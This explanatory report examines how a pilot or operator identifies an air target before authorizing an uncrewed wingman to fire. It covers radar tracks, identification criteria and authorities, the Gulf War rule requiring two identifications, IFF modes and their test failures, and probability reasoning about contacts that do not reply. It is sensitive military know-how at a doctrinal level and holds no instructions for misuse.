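# Identifying an air target before authorizing an uncrewed wingman to fire

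## What the pilot is asked to authorize

An uncrewed wingman is a pilotless jet that flies with crewed aircraft. Its software handles the flying, and a person in another aircraft or on the ground gives it tasks. The US Air Force calls it a collaborative combat aircraft. *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists air-to-air combat among its possible missions, along with ground attack, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. The report also cites official estimates that one might cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter. At that price, an air force could buy more of them and send them into airspace where it would hesitate to send a pilot.

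When the U.S. Air Force announced its first live missile shot from an uncrewed wingman in July 2026, it wrote in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". This leaves open how much the operator knows about the target. Combat identification means establishing what a detected object is, and whose, well enough to decide whether to engage it. A mistake can lead to an attack on one's own or allied forces (fratricide) or on an airliner, or it can let an enemy shoot first.

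By the start of December 2026, both American designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, had production contracts, and each had fired a live missile at a simulated target, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). By then, an F-22 pilot had also directed a single Fury in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). An Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat had already destroyed a real target drone by December 2025, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed. The US Air Force wants at least 500 jets from its first round of purchases by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

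All of these shots used the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that crewed fighters also carry. The Fury carries its weapons on two hardpoints, one under each wing, while the Vengeance can also carry them in an internal bay, which keeps its radar signature small. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, notes that the wingmen will also extend the sensor reach of the fighters they accompany. An uncrewed wingman may well have the best view of a target.

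### Firing at something out of sight

Fighter pilots distinguish dogfights, which take place within visual range, from engagements beyond visual range, where the target is too far away to recognize by eye (Moscioni, 2025, *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*). A fighter ten kilometers away is a speck at best, and an AIM-120 missile can reach several times that distance.

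In a long-range shot, a radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes, which give an object's distance, direction and closing speed. A computer combines successive measurements into a track, its running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. The pilot selects the track, and the computer calculates whether a missile could reach the object's predicted position. After launch, the missile steers toward that position, taking radio corrections from an aircraft that is still tracking the target. Near the end, it switches on its own small radar and homes in on whatever that radar detects.

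That last search looks for an echo in about the right place, moving at about the right speed. It does not recheck whose aircraft made the echo, so if the identity was wrong at launch, it will normally still be wrong at impact. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, a study for Congress, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1993) worried about this problem, because many weapons outrange both the eye and the instruments that might tell friend from foe, and the first hit is often fatal, leaving no chance to notice the error and stop.

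### Four questions under one symbol

The Office's analysts broke an attack into steps. Someone first detects an object, perhaps only as a blip on a radar scope. Someone then classifies it by answering narrower and narrower questions about whether it is a rock or a vehicle, a tank or a troop carrier, American-built or foreign, and, if foreign, whether it belongs to an ally or the enemy. Then someone decides whether to attack. The analysts insist that this decision does not follow automatically from the target's identity, since an air-defense battery can be sure an aircraft is hostile and still have no missile that will reach it.

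For an aircraft at long range the same steps come down to four questions:

- **Is something there?** A steady radar track is good evidence that it is, though a computer can also draw one aircraft twice, or merge two into one.
- **What type is it?** A fighter, a tanker and an airliner differ in how they reflect radar, what they transmit and how they fly.
- **Whose is it?** The type may help here, but it can't settle the matter when both sides fly the same aircraft.
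- **May the crew attack it?** This depends on orders, on where the aircraft is and on what it is doing, as well as on whose it is.

Knowing an object's type is easily mistaken for knowing whose it is. *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts combat identification with the interpretation of reconnaissance photographs. Photo interpreters assume that a vehicle deep inside an enemy country belongs to the enemy, and they concentrate on determining its type. In combat identification, ownership is the harder question. A soldier may see that a vehicle is a truck and still need to know whose it is. The study also warns that future enemies might field weapons similar or identical to those of the United States or its allies, in which case even a correct identification of type would be little evidence of ownership.

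A cockpit display can combine all four answers in one symbol. Suppose a pilot sees the mark for a hostile aircraft, with a speed and a height beside it. The position may be accurate to within a few hundred meters. The type may come from a partial match against a library, and the ownership may be inferred from the type. Whether the crew may attack could depend on an order that nobody has entered into the computer. The symbol shows none of this, and good evidence for one answer can make the others look better supported than they are. A track that moves smoothly across the screen looks trustworthy, but the smoothness is evidence that something is there and hardly any evidence of whose it is.

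Keeping the questions separate also helps when something goes wrong. The analysts found that very few fratricides came from mechanical failure alone. Almost all involved people making deliberate but mistaken decisions, and correct information at any one step could have prevented the fratricide. Assessing an authorization therefore requires establishing what the person knew at each step, and a statement such as "the pilot had a hostile track" is too broad for this because it combines the answers to several questions.

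### Whose sensor, whose missile

In the simplest case, a pilot fires on a contact that the pilot's own radar is tracking. The pilot doesn't see an aircraft and depends on software to turn radar echoes into a track, but knows firsthand how the measurement was made and notices if the contact flickers. The pilot can also point the radar again, change course for a better look, or use IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded radio signal that a properly equipped friendly aircraft answers automatically.

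The track may instead come from another platform, such as a radar aircraft two hundred kilometers to the rear, over Link 16, the main US and NATO tactical radio network for sharing tracks, identities and orders. This gives the pilot a much wider picture and makes it possible to fire without finding the target first, but the pilot no longer knows how the target was identified. Someone on the radar aircraft may have checked the identity three ways or may have passed along what another unit sent, and the symbol can look the same in both cases. The pilot can still make some checks because the missile leaves from the pilot's own aircraft, which must be within missile range of the target and is often close enough to check the track with its own radar.

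With an uncrewed wingman, the pilot authorizes another aircraft to fire, at a track that the pilot's own sensors may never have held. In the Australian test, Boeing (2025) reported, an F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target, all three aircraft in the team received the data, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft gave the authorization, and the Ghost Bat fired. The sensor, the decision and the missile were on three different aircraft. (Boeing did not say whether the Wedgetail's own radar also held the target. Since the target was a drone launched for the purpose, the crews had no real doubt about whose it was.)

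The person who authorizes the shot doesn't have to be a pilot. *Cockpit or Command Center*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the better choice between control from the cockpit and control from a command center depends on the mission. It favors the cockpit when plans must change by the minute and the command center when many aircraft must act together. An operator in a command center has a wider view and no airplane to fly, but also has no radar to point.

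The wingman's shot adds three difficulties to those of a relayed track. The most obvious is the pilot's distance from the sensor. A pilot who stays back while the wingman goes forward, which is much of the reason for having a wingman, may be too far from the target to check it with the fighter's own equipment. The pilot can in principle ask the wingman to look again, but the second look uses the same sensor and software, so it may repeat an earlier error for the same reason. A check is most useful when it brings independent evidence, meaning evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason as the first.

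A pilot could receive requests to fire in quick succession, each about a different contact. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Air Force's early plans assumed two wingmen for each advanced fighter. If each of a Fury's hardpoints holds one missile, a pilot with two Furies has four shots to authorize in addition to the fighter's own. CSIS imagines ten fighters flying with a hundred wingmen. Nobody has flown anything like that, but *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that several of the American drones had flown together and practiced beyond-visual-range tactics.

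Whether this overloads the pilot is an open question. CSIS argues that wingmen unable to adapt on their own would give pilots more information than a human mind can process, especially under stress and fear, and that wingmen able to adapt would reduce the load. The argument seems plausible, but it concerns future aircraft and is not based on workload measurements. A pilot who copes by leaving more to the software may also leave it some of the checking of a target's identity.

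Finally, authorizing a wingman requires a working radio link, which the pilot doesn't need when firing from the fighter. The pilot uses the link to receive the track, send the permission and withdraw it if something changes. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot controlled a stand-in drone with a tablet over such a link, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. Even a link that never fails can deliver information late. An aircraft at 300 meters per second covers three kilometers in ten seconds, so two aircraft flying near each other could trade places in that time. A permission based on the positions shown on the pilot's screen might then be wrong.

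### Judgment or endorsement

Descriptions of how humans and uncrewed aircraft divide the work usually leave the weighty decisions to the human. Moscioni quotes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which expects a person to select and prioritize targets while the machine handles maneuver and the details of tactics. But a person can select a target from a list while knowing nothing about it beyond what is on the list.

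In this report, an authorization is a *judgment* about the target if something the pilot knew or checked could have changed the decision. It is an *endorsement* if the pilot, shown the same symbol on the screen, would have said yes whatever the aircraft really was. Suppose the symbol is still "hostile" but the aircraft is a friendly fighter coming home with a dead transponder. The authorization was a judgment if something the pilot knew or checked would have looked different in that case and led to a refusal. Otherwise, the pilot endorsed a machine's conclusion, however long the pilot thought about it.

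Suppose the machines wrongly label a fraction *p* of friendly aircraft as hostile, each such label leads to a request to fire, and the pilot catches the error in a fraction *c* of those requests. The share of friendly aircraft that end up under an authorized attack is then *p*(1 − *c*). Under pure endorsement *c* is zero, so the share is *p*, the same as with no person involved. With invented figures, if *p* were one in a thousand and the pilot caught nine errors in ten, the share would drop to one in ten thousand. The words "because of something the person knew or checked" exclude a pilot who refuses requests at random. Refusing a random tenth of requests would catch a tenth of the errors, but it would also block a tenth of the sound shots.

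In a single authorization, a pilot can judge one of the four questions and merely endorse the answer supplied for another. A pilot who holds fire because the wingman is down to its last missile, or because the target is about to cross a border, has made a real decision about whether to attack, but not a judgment about whose aircraft the target is. So a record of pilots sometimes refusing authorization doesn't by itself show that they were checking identities.

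Even a pilot with a radar contact of the fighter's own takes a great deal on trust, so the difference is partly one of degree, and one might object that the definition is too demanding. Endorsement can also be the right policy. If the machines err less often than a hurried human does, a pilot who overrules them will on balance do harm. But the safety then comes from the machines, so whoever assesses the system needs the machines' error rate and shouldn't count the pilot as a second safeguard.

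The pilot can also draw on knowledge from well before the contact appeared. Gen. Dale White, who oversees the program, said in the U.S. Air Force announcement that the aircraft can run the weapon sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters", so the pilot makes some of the decisions before the request to fire. A pilot who remembers from the morning briefing that friendly tankers will return along a certain route at a certain hour has reason to doubt a hostile symbol on that route, even with no sensor pointed at it.

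## Setting the identification rules before the flight

The tanker route in that morning briefing comes from orders that a headquarters staff wrote before the flight. The same orders specify what evidence makes a contact friendly or hostile, who may declare it so, and when crews may shoot. These rules determine much of what a symbol can mean before the pilot sees it.

American doctrine on identifying air targets is public. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), or Joint Publication 3-01. The Joint Chiefs reissued it in 2023 and changed one word in its definition of combat identification, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

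Rules of engagement are the orders stating when and against whom force may be used. They can forbid all shots beyond visual range, or shots across a border. Identification criteria are narrower and list the evidence a crew needs before calling a contact friendly or hostile. Pilots normally find the current version of both in the special instructions that accompany the list of missions.

### Positive and procedural identification

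Positive identification is based on physical evidence about the particular aircraft. Someone has seen it, tracked it from takeoff, detected its radar transmissions, or received a correct IFF reply from it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also accept a radar contact that matches a position report passed over an authenticated radio.

Procedural identification uses an aircraft's behavior to judge whether it is friendly. Planners assign routes, altitudes, headings and times to friendly aircraft. Crews assume that a contact following these assignments is friendly, and may assume that a contact deviating from them is hostile if nobody has positively identified it.

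In an extreme case, planners close a strip of airspace to all friendly aircraft so that a missile battery can treat anything entering it as hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), the full study to which *Avoiding Fratricide* belongs, describes such strips and the undefended corridors that let friendly aircraft through. Planners have to move the corridors often, so a crew following yesterday's order could fly in the wrong place and look like an enemy even if all its equipment worked properly.

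The same goes for a damaged fighter that takes the shortest way home. The airspace plan is therefore supposed to include procedures for recovering aircraft that can't identify themselves. Civil traffic needs its own provision because an international air corridor stays open to civilian aircraft, even those an adversary operates, until the proper authority closes it. An aircraft is therefore not a target just because it belongs to the enemy.

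Formation assessment, a common method, mixes the two kinds of evidence. A crew identifies one aircraft, perhaps from very good positive evidence, and applies the result to others flying close to it. The Office of Technology Assessment judged this usually accurate, but pointed out that a friendly fighter chasing an enemy could look like part of the enemy's formation. A display might then show both aircraft with the same hostile symbol, even though the crew has examined only one.

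### "Bandit" and "hostile"

Crews report identities over the radio in brevity words, which have fixed meanings. The US list is ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025); ALSSA is a center that writes manuals for all the US services. These are the words that bear most directly on identity:

| Word | Meaning in air-to-air use |
|---|---|
| Bogey | A contact whose identity is unknown |
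| Paint | The contact answered IFF with a correct code |
| Print | Noncooperative recognition gave a valid result |
| Outlaw | The contact met the criteria for point of origin |
| Rider | A bogey that is keeping to the airspace rules |
| Gopher | A bogey that has broken the safe-passage rules |
| Bandit | Positively identified as an enemy under the theater's criteria |
| Hostile | Identified as an enemy, with clearance to fire under the theater's rules of engagement |

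The terms "paint," "print" and "outlaw" each describe a piece of evidence. "Bandit" means the aircraft has been identified as an enemy's. According to ALSSA, the word implies no authority to engage, so a pilot who hears it still has to find out whether anyone may shoot. "Hostile" includes the authority to engage.

The definition of the radio word "hostile" includes a warning not to confuse it with the same term on a tactical data link. On a data link, "hostile" is one of the identities a track can have, alongside friendly, neutral and unknown. The joint force commander approves the meaning of each label and can change it, so what follows from a hostile label depends on the operation. A pilot who sees a hostile symbol beside a wingman's request to fire could easily confuse it with the radio word and assume a permission that nobody has given.

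Allies don't fully share this vocabulary. ALSSA compared its list with NATO's list of October 2023 and marked "hostile" as not a NATO brevity word. Both lists give "bandit" the same air-to-air meaning, but they define "gopher" differently. Coalition partners therefore most need to agree explicitly beforehand on "hostile", the word that carries permission to fire.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three powers that determine who may use these words. Identification authority is the power to assign an identity to an unknown contact. Commit authority is the power to prepare to engage, for example by sending a fighter to intercept. Engagement authority is the power to permit the attack. The joint force commander can delegate all three through the area air defense commander to regional and sector commanders, but need not delegate them together. A commander worried about escalation may let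 a sector commander send fighters toward a contact but reserve the decision to fire for headquarters.

Declaring a contact a bandit requires identification authority. Declaring it hostile requires both that authority and clearance to fire, which the rules may give in advance or reserve for someone with engagement authority. The orders for each operation specify which crews and controllers have identification or engagement authority, so a fighter pilot might have both in one war and neither in the next. Commanders always keep a separate right to respond in self-defense to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

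### How the criteria combine evidence

Staffs arrange the criteria in an identification matrix, a logic tree that sorts each track into a category. Matrices used in real operations are generally secret. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), which covers combat identification, has appendices on a classified network. But the published vocabulary is enough to sketch a plausible matrix.

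A contact that does not answer IFF stays a bogey for now if it is following a safe-passage route. If it isn't, the crew checks whether recognition equipment identifies it as an enemy type and whether its radar history leads back to an enemy airfield. If both are true, the contact becomes a bandit. It becomes hostile if the rules of engagement also allow an attack on that kind of aircraft in that place.

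Each branch is included because the evidence on the others is weak by itself. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but the Office of Technology Assessment stressed that silence is not positive evidence of an enemy, since a neutral aircraft or a friend with a broken transponder may also fail to reply.

An aircraft's origin seems to be much stronger evidence of whose side it is on than its silence, or than its type when both sides may fly that type. If a radar aircraft tracked a fighter from takeoff on an enemy runway, few people would dispute whose it was. But this evidence holds only while the track is unbroken. When the fighter passes close to a friendly aircraft or disappears behind a mountain, the radar operator can no longer be sure which later echo is the fighter.

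Combining two identification tests can greatly reduce the number of friendly aircraft mistaken for enemies, but it can also miss some enemies. In a hypothetical battle, 1,000 aircraft are in the air, of which 900 are friendly and 100 are enemy. One friendly aircraft in twenty fails to answer IFF, and no enemy answers. A rule that treats every aircraft that fails to answer as hostile picks out all 100 enemies and 45 friends. If the rule also requires the aircraft to be identified as an enemy type, using equipment that recognizes 80% of enemies and mislabels 2% of friends, it picks out 80 enemies and about one friend.

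That improvement depends on the two errors being independent. If both checks used the same wrong position and so examined the wrong aircraft, the added requirement might remove few of the 45 mistakes. The stricter rule also lets 20 enemies through, and some of them will be armed.

### The two-identification rule of 1991

The best-documented criteria for long-range shots come from the 1991 Gulf War. In *Joint Operations in the Gulf War*, a thesis for a US Air Force school, Carpenter (1994) reconstructed the dispute over these criteria from interviews with the commanders. Lt. Gen. Chuck Horner, who ran the air campaign, required fighters to identify a target in two independent ways before firing beyond visual range. His deputy for operations, Maj. Gen. John Corder, described these as "two separate, independent, physics-based ways of identifying the guy as hostile".

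Horner thought a looser rule would add more danger than it removed. Large numbers of coalition aircraft would be over Iraq, including stealth aircraft at night, and he did not expect the Iraqi air force to be much of a threat.

The rule affected American fighters differently depending on their equipment. Most Air Force fighters could both interrogate a contact's IFF and identify it electronically. The Navy's F-14 could interrogate but lacked the more advanced electronic identification, and the F/A-18 had the reverse problem. The rule also took away much of the advantage of the F-14's Phoenix missile, which could hit targets 55 or 60 miles away. Some naval officers suspected the Air Force of writing the criteria to keep the kills for itself.

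The Navy proposed using AWACS radar aircraft to tell friend from enemy. Air Force commanders refused to rely on AWACS alone because its reported positions could be five or six miles off, enough to assign an identity to the wrong aircraft. Under this standard, an uncrewed wingman with one means of identification would have needed a second, and an identity relayed by a distant radar aircraft might not have counted.

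Horner eventually agreed to let F-14s fire at long range in areas known to hold no allied aircraft. Officers on his staff thought the concession unnecessary and risky, and they wrote the special instructions in a way that blocked it. Vice Adm. Stan Arthur, the naval commander, noticed after a while but had more pressing things to do. Crews therefore flew under stricter rules than the two commanders had agreed.

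Carpenter examined one alleged fratricide, the shooting down of a Navy A-6 by an F-14 on the first night. Arthur's investigation found that it hadn't happened, and Carpenter reached the same conclusion, though Corder remained convinced that it had. Arthur also believed that F-14s with more freedom to fire might have destroyed more of the Iraqi aircraft that fled to Iran.

Iraqi fighters never seriously threatened coalition attackers after the first few days. Horner's judgment looks right for that war, but the war was an easy test of it. Waiting for a second identification does very little harm when the enemy seldom gets a shot off, and a commander can't infer from that experience how much harm the same rule would do against an air force with long-range missiles of its own.

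### Strict and loose criteria

Loose identification criteria lead to the deaths of friends and civilians, while strict criteria give enemies time to shoot first. The Office of Technology Assessment plotted this tradeoff as a curve of total losses against the strictness of the precautions. With no precautions, losses from friendly fire are high. Tightening the precautions reduces total losses up to the point where further hesitation would add more losses from enemy fire than it would prevent from friendly fire, and the best setting is at that point.

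The curve is a sketch, and nobody in a headquarters knows its shape for the current war. It also leaves out the passengers of an airliner, because *F* and *E* include only losses to one's own side. A commander who minimized only the total of *F* and *E* would choose criteria that are too loose.

The best setting depends on what the force is defending. The study compared an aircraft carrier with a large stretch of land. A single attacker that reaches a carrier can disable it and strand its aircraft, so in wartime the Navy makes an approaching aircraft prove that it is friendly or at least harmless. Over land, an intruder that gets past one fighter still has to get past other fighters and missile batteries, and each possible target is worth less. Defenders there assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they have positive evidence against it, so they might take a closer look at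 a silent contact that a carrier's defenders would fire on.

It also depends on the mix of aircraft in the sky. The analysts noted that when the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly. Suppose the invented example had 990 friendly aircraft and 10 enemies, with the same equipment. Treating silence as hostile would then pick out about 50 friends along with the 10 enemies, so most of the aircraft labeled hostile would be friendly.

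The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave it to the commander to weigh confidence in an identification against the risk of getting it wrong. They give the example of a mass raid by aircraft and cruise missiles that may be carrying weapons of mass destruction. In such a raid, a commander might accept weaker identification, and more danger to friendly aircraft, rather than let one attacker through.

A commander could hold an uncrewed wingman to stricter identification criteria than a crewed fighter, and send it closer for a better look, because nobody aboard dies if it waits too long. Stricter criteria work less well when the contact is threatening the crewed aircraft behind the wingman, because the delay puts their pilots at risk.

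### Loading the criteria into software

Some weapon systems already identify tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list aircraft carriers, ships with the Aegis air-defense system and Patriot missile batteries as examples, and describe the function as having no one in the loop. Automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but the Joint Chiefs warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or protection for an enemy wrongly labeled a friend. A wingman that sorted contacts against preloaded criteria would do much the same job, with a person authorizing the shot afterward.

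Identification criteria written in words have to be converted to numbers before software can apply them. A crew can read "recognized enemy type" and argue over a doubtful case, but a program needs a minimum score for a match. "Enemy point of origin" requires a boundary on a map and a limit on how long a track may vanish before its origin stops counting. A two-second limit would make the software discard good evidence whenever the radar briefly lost the target. If the limit were 60 seconds, an aircraft flying at 300 meters per second could travel 18 kilometers unseen, and the software might attribute its takeoff to a different aircraft.

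The joint force commander approves the criteria, but it's much less clear who would approve the sixty-second threshold. An engineer at the manufacturer might choose it years before the war. In 1991 the way the staff drafted the special instructions determined which shots F-14 crews could take, but at least Arthur could read the instructions and see what had happened. A threshold inside a program is harder to notice. The "pilot-defined parameters" of the American tests don't necessarily help, since a pilot might choose where and when to attack bandits while using someone else's definition of a bandit.

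The Office of Technology Assessment reported that gunners in exercises who had just come under attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. A program with fixed thresholds doesn't change its standard after an attack, and engineers can test it on recorded flights beforehand and count its mistakes. But every wingman with the same program makes the same mistakes, so asking a second wingman to confirm the first one's answer may add little independent evidence.

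Criteria also change during a campaign, sometimes along with the rules of engagement. A crew can hear about a change over the radio, but a wingman needs new data. If one of a pilot's two wingmen misses the update, the two could identify the same contact differently. Exceptions have to be entered too. Without the procedure for bringing home a damaged aircraft that can't identify itself, the program would register that aircraft only as a silent contact off its assigned route.

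The rules also need to define carefully what counts as silence. A contact may have received a question and not answered, its answer may have been lost in interference, or nobody may have asked. A crew would probably remember which of these happened, but a program that stores all three as "no friendly reply" would count the missing reply as evidence against an aircraft that was never asked.

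## Asking an aircraft to identify itself

An IFF reply arrives only if equipment on both aircraft works. One aircraft needs an interrogator to send the question, and the other needs a transponder to send the answer. Some aircraft carry only a transponder, so they can answer but not ask. Others carry both, sometimes in a single unit. US F-16s are getting a combined unit that passed certification in September (Singsit, 2026, *BAE Systems’ new IFF system gains certification for USAF F-16*).

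An exchange goes like this:

1. The interrogator sends a short burst of pulses at 1,030 megahertz, through an antenna pointed roughly at the contact.
2. The target's transponder receives the burst and decodes it. If the question is encrypted, the transponder checks it against a secret key that someone loaded beforehand, and discards a question that fails the check.
3. The transponder computes the answer, using the key again, and transmits it at 1,090 megahertz.
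4. The interrogator checks the answer against its own copy of the key. The delay gives the target's distance, and the antenna gives its direction.
5. A computer compares that position with the radar contacts and attaches the reply to the one that fits best.

The pilot normally sees only the result of the last step, in which the computer attaches the reply to a track. The result appears as a friendly symbol or a small mark on the track. This step can go wrong even when the radio exchange has worked. An antenna beam three degrees wide is about five kilometers across at a distance of 100 kilometers. If a friendly fighter and an enemy are both in the beam at similar distances, the computer may attach the friend's reply to the enemy's track, so that the enemy is marked as friendly and the friend appears not to have replied.

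### The modes

Interrogators can send several kinds of query, called modes. Air traffic controllers use some of these modes for airliners, and military aircraft reply to those too.

| Mode | Users | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | A two-digit code for the mission |
| 2 | Military | A four-digit code for the unit or aircraft |
| 3/A | Military and civil | A four-digit code that a controller assigns |
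| C | Military and civil | The aircraft's altitude, from its pressure sensor |
| S | Mainly civil | An address belonging to one aircraft, with other data |
| 4 | Military, now replaced | An encrypted answer that marks a friend |
| 5 | Military | An encrypted answer with more data |

Only Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted. The civil modes need no secret equipment, according to *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2011) from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that oversees arms sales to allies. A civil reply therefore shows that an aircraft has an ordinary transponder set to a particular code. This helps a controller who has a flight plan to compare it with, but it's much weaker evidence of ownership than an encrypted reply. Codes set by hand also depend on everyone having the same instructions. The two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that American fighters shot down over northern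 Iraq in 1994 were using a code meant for a different area.

Mode 4 dates from the 1950s. Its users changed the code once a day, whereas Mode 5 changes it every few seconds to frustrate an adversary, according to Aviation Today's *Raytheon preparing military aircraft IFF Mode 5 mandate next June* (2019). Mode 5 also works better when aircraft fly close together. Replies sent at almost the same moment can garble each other, so a Mode 5 transponder waits a short random time before it answers.

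The most important addition for a shooter is the lethal interrogation, a last attempt to get a valid reply just before releasing a weapon. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal 2014 report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, describes how it works. A working Mode 5 transponder answers even if its crew has left it in standby, which gives a crew that forgot to turn it back on one more chance to be identified.

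Mode 5 has two levels. A Level 1 reply does the same job as a Mode 4 reply and adds a number that identifies the individual aircraft. A Level 2 reply also includes the aircraft's reported position. The extra data mainly helps match replies to contacts. With only a direction and a distance, a computer may be unable to determine which of two contacts replied. A reported position could resolve this if the aircraft's navigation is accurate. Neither level gives any information about an aircraft that doesn't reply.

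Breaking Defense's *Just like Top Gun* (2020) reported that the Pentagon had ordered all its systems to convert to Mode 5 by June 30, 2020. RTX, which makes IFF equipment, says that the responsible office stopped generating Mode 4 keys that month. Allies had to convert separately. In 2011 DSCA planned to approve foreign sales of the new equipment only where a partner had a proven need to work with US forces. The first dual-mode sets sold abroad were to have only Mode 4 working. An allied aircraft that has not yet been converted cannot answer a Mode 5 interrogation, even if its transponder is working properly.

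### What a missing reply means

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because sending one requires the right equipment and a current key, and an enemy normally has neither. The main doubt is whether the computer matched the reply to the right contact.

Silence is much weaker evidence than a reply. A friend's transponder may have failed, or the crew may have switched it off and forgotten about it. When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the jet's IFF had probably failed without its crew knowing. A working transponder may also hold the wrong key, or none, because someone made a mistake on the ground. The aircraft might then still answer in the civil modes, which would hint that it isn't an enemy.

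Mode 5 provides "line-of-sight" identification, according to *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone*, published by the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), so a mountain can block the signal. The target's own wing or fuselage can also block it by hiding the antenna during a turn. In that case, replies may resume a few seconds later, when the aircraft rolls level.

A missing reply may also be due to a fault in the interrogator. A broken interrogator gets no replies from anyone, and its operator may conclude that many unidentified aircraft are nearby. One sign of this fault would be that aircraft already known to be friendly have stopped replying too. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that failed equipment contributed when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024. And an airliner or a neutral country's fighter has no reason to carry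 the key.

All of these can produce the same symbol on a pilot's screen. The pilot learns only that the computer has matched no valid reply to this contact.

### What the tests found

The US services built their Mode 5 equipment in separate programs. In its fiscal 2006 report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, the test office DOT&E warned that sets from different makers might therefore not work together and might fail to prevent fratricide.

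The Navy ran a trial in July 2009. DOT&E's report on the trial, also titled *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, listed false targets, reliability below the required level, and several incompatibilities with the Aegis air-defense system. Targets also swapped track identities, which is especially dangerous because both tracks still appear on the screen with identities, so nothing looks wrong.

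A fuller operational test followed in October and November 2011. Mode 5 did significantly better than Mode 4, and no hardware or software failed. But DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* recorded short battery life, trouble loading the cryptographic keys, and anti-tamper features that were too easy to set off. Any of these could plausibly keep a friendly aircraft from sending a valid reply. The office also found that faults in connecting Mode 5 to Aegis could lead a ship's crew to make a wrong decision about whether to engage.

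The Navy and the test office described the 2011 test differently. NAVAIR wrote that the test had shown the system to be "Effective and Suitable". The test office said bad weather had cut the test so short that it couldn't fully assess either quality under realistic conditions, although the individual components had met their requirements. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the components may well have worked as designed. But preventing fratricide depends on all the components working together, often with one service's interrogator querying another's transponder, and the test produced too little data about that.

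In June 2013 the services tested again off the US East Coast, with allied aircraft taking part. Crews flew 272 of 294 planned sorties. DOT&E judged many of the sets compatible, including those on the F-15 and some F-16s, which is evidence that the separate programs mostly worked together. Patriot and Aegis both had trouble making full use of the lethal interrogation, and DOT&E put the details in a classified assessment. Aegis also couldn't join the exercise at first because the Navy had published the wrong start-up procedure for its interrogator. In wartime, an operator who followed that procedure might have had no working Mode 5 interrogator. The Navy later corrected the manual.

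Some command aircraft and ground stations received valid Mode 5 replies but couldn't pass them on directly over Link 16, because their software used different versions of the message standard. So a radar aircraft's crew could know that a contact was friendly while a fighter pilot relying on the network did not.

These results are more than a decade old, and the services planned fixes for most of the faults. The results are better evidence of how IFF fails than of how often it fails today. None of the reports gives the fraction of friendly aircraft that don't reply to an IFF interrogation, which is the figure an assessor would most want.

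Friendly fire has continued since the conversion deadline. On December 4, 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary US military finding reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). Friendly fire had already brought down three F-15s in the early weeks of the same war. The military did not mention IFF in its statement about the F-16 and is still investigating, so it is too early to blame a missing reply.

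### How likely is a silent contact to be hostile?

The answer depends on how often friends fail to reply and on how many of the aircraft in the area are hostile. The invented battle used earlier to compare identification rules, with 900 friends, 100 enemies and, for now, no civil aircraft, shows how much the second figure matters.

As before, 5% of friends fail to reply, which makes 45 silent friends. Now suppose that 99% of hostiles fail to reply, rather than all of them. The other 1% allows for replies that the computer attaches to the wrong aircraft. With 99 silent hostiles, there are 144 silent contacts in total, so the probability that a silent contact is hostile is 99/144, or 0.69, and almost a third of the silent contacts are friends.

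In general, if *h* is the share of contacts that are hostile, *s* the share of hostiles that are silent and *m* the share of friends that are silent, then

P(hostile, given silence) = *sh* / (*sh* + *m*(1 − *h*)).

It's easy to look at the 99% and conclude that a silent contact is 99% likely to be hostile. But the 99% is the probability of silence given a hostile aircraft, and the pilot needs the probability of a hostile aircraft given silence. Here are the results for other shares of hostile aircraft, with the same equipment:

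| Share of contacts that are hostile | Probability that a silent contact is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.95 |

The equipment is equally good in every row of the table. An aircraft that doesn't reply is probably a friend with a fault if it is over a force's own airfields, where nearly everything in the air is friendly, but probably an enemy if it is over an enemy airfield. A crew that interprets silence the same way in both places will misread it, and so will software that gives silence a fixed score.

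The probability that a silent contact is hostile also depends heavily on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If 10% of contacts are hostile, the probability is 0.92 when only 1% of friends fail to reply and 0.35 when 20% do. Better maintenance and careful key loading therefore make silence stronger evidence that a contact is hostile, without any change to the interrogator.

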